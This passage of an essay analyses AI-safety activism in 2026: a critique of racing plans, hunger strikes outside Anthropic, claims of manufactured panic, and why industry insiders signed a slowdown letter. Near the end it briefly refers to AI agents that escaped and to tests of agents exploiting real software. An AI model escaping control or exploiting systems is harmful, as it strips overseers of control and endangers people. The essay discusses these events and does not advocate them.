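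Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and had admired Alexander since his teens, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalist plan to win the race. In his view, both plans assume that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should go faster. He thought the San Francisco area's AI intellectuals had given up on building large coalitions and now trusted a small one. He said he had only medium confidence in these claims.

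Plan C also needs a lead long enough for safety work. A company that is three months ahead but needs a year to make its system safe must either release an unsafe system or let a rival overtake it. The letter's signatories expected automated research to speed everyone up, which would make the length of any lead harder to predict.

Coxon's resignation gives SURA some support, since hundreds of sign-ups and a change of attitude in Congress followed it. Later resignations may attract less notice, and each one takes a cautious employee out of a company. The example is therefore better evidence that some employees should resign publicly than that all of them should.

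### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike on 23 November outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Guido Reichstadter had fasted for 30 days in 2025. A second striker soon joined him. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes Callender saying that Anthropic should stop recursive self-improvement, spend all its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users directly. He also asked Californians to call their governor and request a legislative session on the subject. He said it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and that OpenAI would be next.

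Callender set easier terms for ending his strike than Reichstadter had. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which Anthropic could publish without waiting for a rival or a government. The company had already told investors that autumn that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", so the warning would mostly repeat that disclosure to customers.

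On 2 December, Callender's tenth day, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, asked whether the AI-safety movement was ready for drastic measures. The article describes a gap between how urgent the movement's advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take such measures. More than 1,300 employees had signed a letter, while four people had accepted arrest at Anthropic's doors and two had stopped eating.

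This gap may reflect doubts about whether hunger strikes work, though campaigners see it as a lack of courage. Someone who believes there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction has no reason to fast unless fasting would lower that chance. Critics of the 2025 strikes doubted that it would, partly because most people had never heard the case against AI. That reason is weaker now that, according to Rodriguez, two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Researchers who still object to fasting or blockades could reasonably say what else they would do if they believed the danger was a few years away. Buterin's question is more uncomfortable for the letter's signatories, because many of them are still building the systems they warned about.

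### The charge of manufactured panic, and the president's refusal

Other people thought the fear was artificial. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks and called the September marchers "a small but vocal contingent". In October Mowshowitz described a wider effort to discredit anyone connected with AI safety, mainly by attacking effective altruism, so that people would take sides along party lines.

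Some facts fit the charge that the panic was manufactured. The San Francisco crowds were small. Pull the Plug's anonymous backer works in the AI industry, and people from the industry fund several other campaigns too. But all campaigns have organisers and most have donors, including the ones that oppose regulation. To prove the charge, a critic would have to show that the fear is insincere or baseless. The employees' letter makes insincerity unlikely, since a slowdown could cost many of its signatories a lot of money. A sceptic might answer that warnings about AI's power also advertise it, and that asking for future tools requires no sacrifice now. That objection is stronger against the executives than against people such as Coxon who gave up their jobs.

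President Trump refused to slow AI down. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), and said he wanted the companies to "self-police". The employees had asked his government to support an international effort because they thought competition kept any company from slowing down alone. Like the protesters over the previous three years, they now had a demand that the people in power would not grant.

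### Why insiders spoke up in 2026

Each side of the old dispute can claim the letter and the essay as a success. Researchers can say that people inside the field persuaded their colleagues. Amodei and several other signatories had worried about AI for years, and policy organisations helped to find wording that a chief scientist could sign. Some signatories drew on their own work. Dawn Song, for example, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Buck Shlegeris had recommended this kind of patient, technical persuasion. It explains the form of the letter well, but not why the letter appeared in July 2026, since many of the signatories had been worried for a long time.

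Campaigners can argue that outside pressure made it safe for insiders to speak. Protesters at company offices had asked for a conditional pause long before any executive wrote about pacing, and Shapira counts the letter among the signs that people were starting to agree with PauseAI. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, said that some people in the industry "want to be stopped by an external force" because they feel unable to stop by themselves. Mowshowitz called that autumn's wave of insiders speaking out a "preference cascade", in which each person who reveals a hidden opinion makes it easier for others to do the same.

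However, colleagues' signatures could have started the cascade just as well as protesters. Speaking out may not have been very safe, either. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October, and if it fired them for what they had said, others will have noticed. The resemblance between Trazzi's demand and the letter is also weak evidence that one influenced the other. Anyone who considers a race for long will think of stopping together, as Grace had in 2022.

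Another possibility is that these changes were mainly a response to events. The letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, sign-ups followed the news closely, and congressional staff changed their tone within weeks. But the letter is about automated research and does not mention the Hugging Face attack, and organisers would probably have needed more than a week to collect over a thousand names at rival companies. The attack may have added signatures to a letter that was already circulating.

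The organisers could settle part of this by publishing the date of the first draft and the number of people who signed before OpenAI's disclosure. If most had signed by then, the attack cannot have been the main cause. Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories of the 2023 letter why they had signed, and interviewers could ask the new signatories when they changed their minds and what they had just read, seen or heard. If outside pressure mattered, some should mention the protests, the polls or a fear of public anger, and a larger share of staff should have signed at offices that protesters visited than at similar offices they didn't visit. If insiders persuaded them, signatures should cluster in teams whose senior members signed early.

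On the evidence so far, the summer's events best explain why the change came when it did, and years of work by insiders best explain why there was a text that executives would accept. The campaigners' contribution is clearest in Washington, where their volunteers were already visiting offices when legislators' staff wanted answers. If company staff still ask for a slowdown after a year in which no more agents escape, that would suggest that arguments and pressure mattered more than the summer's events.
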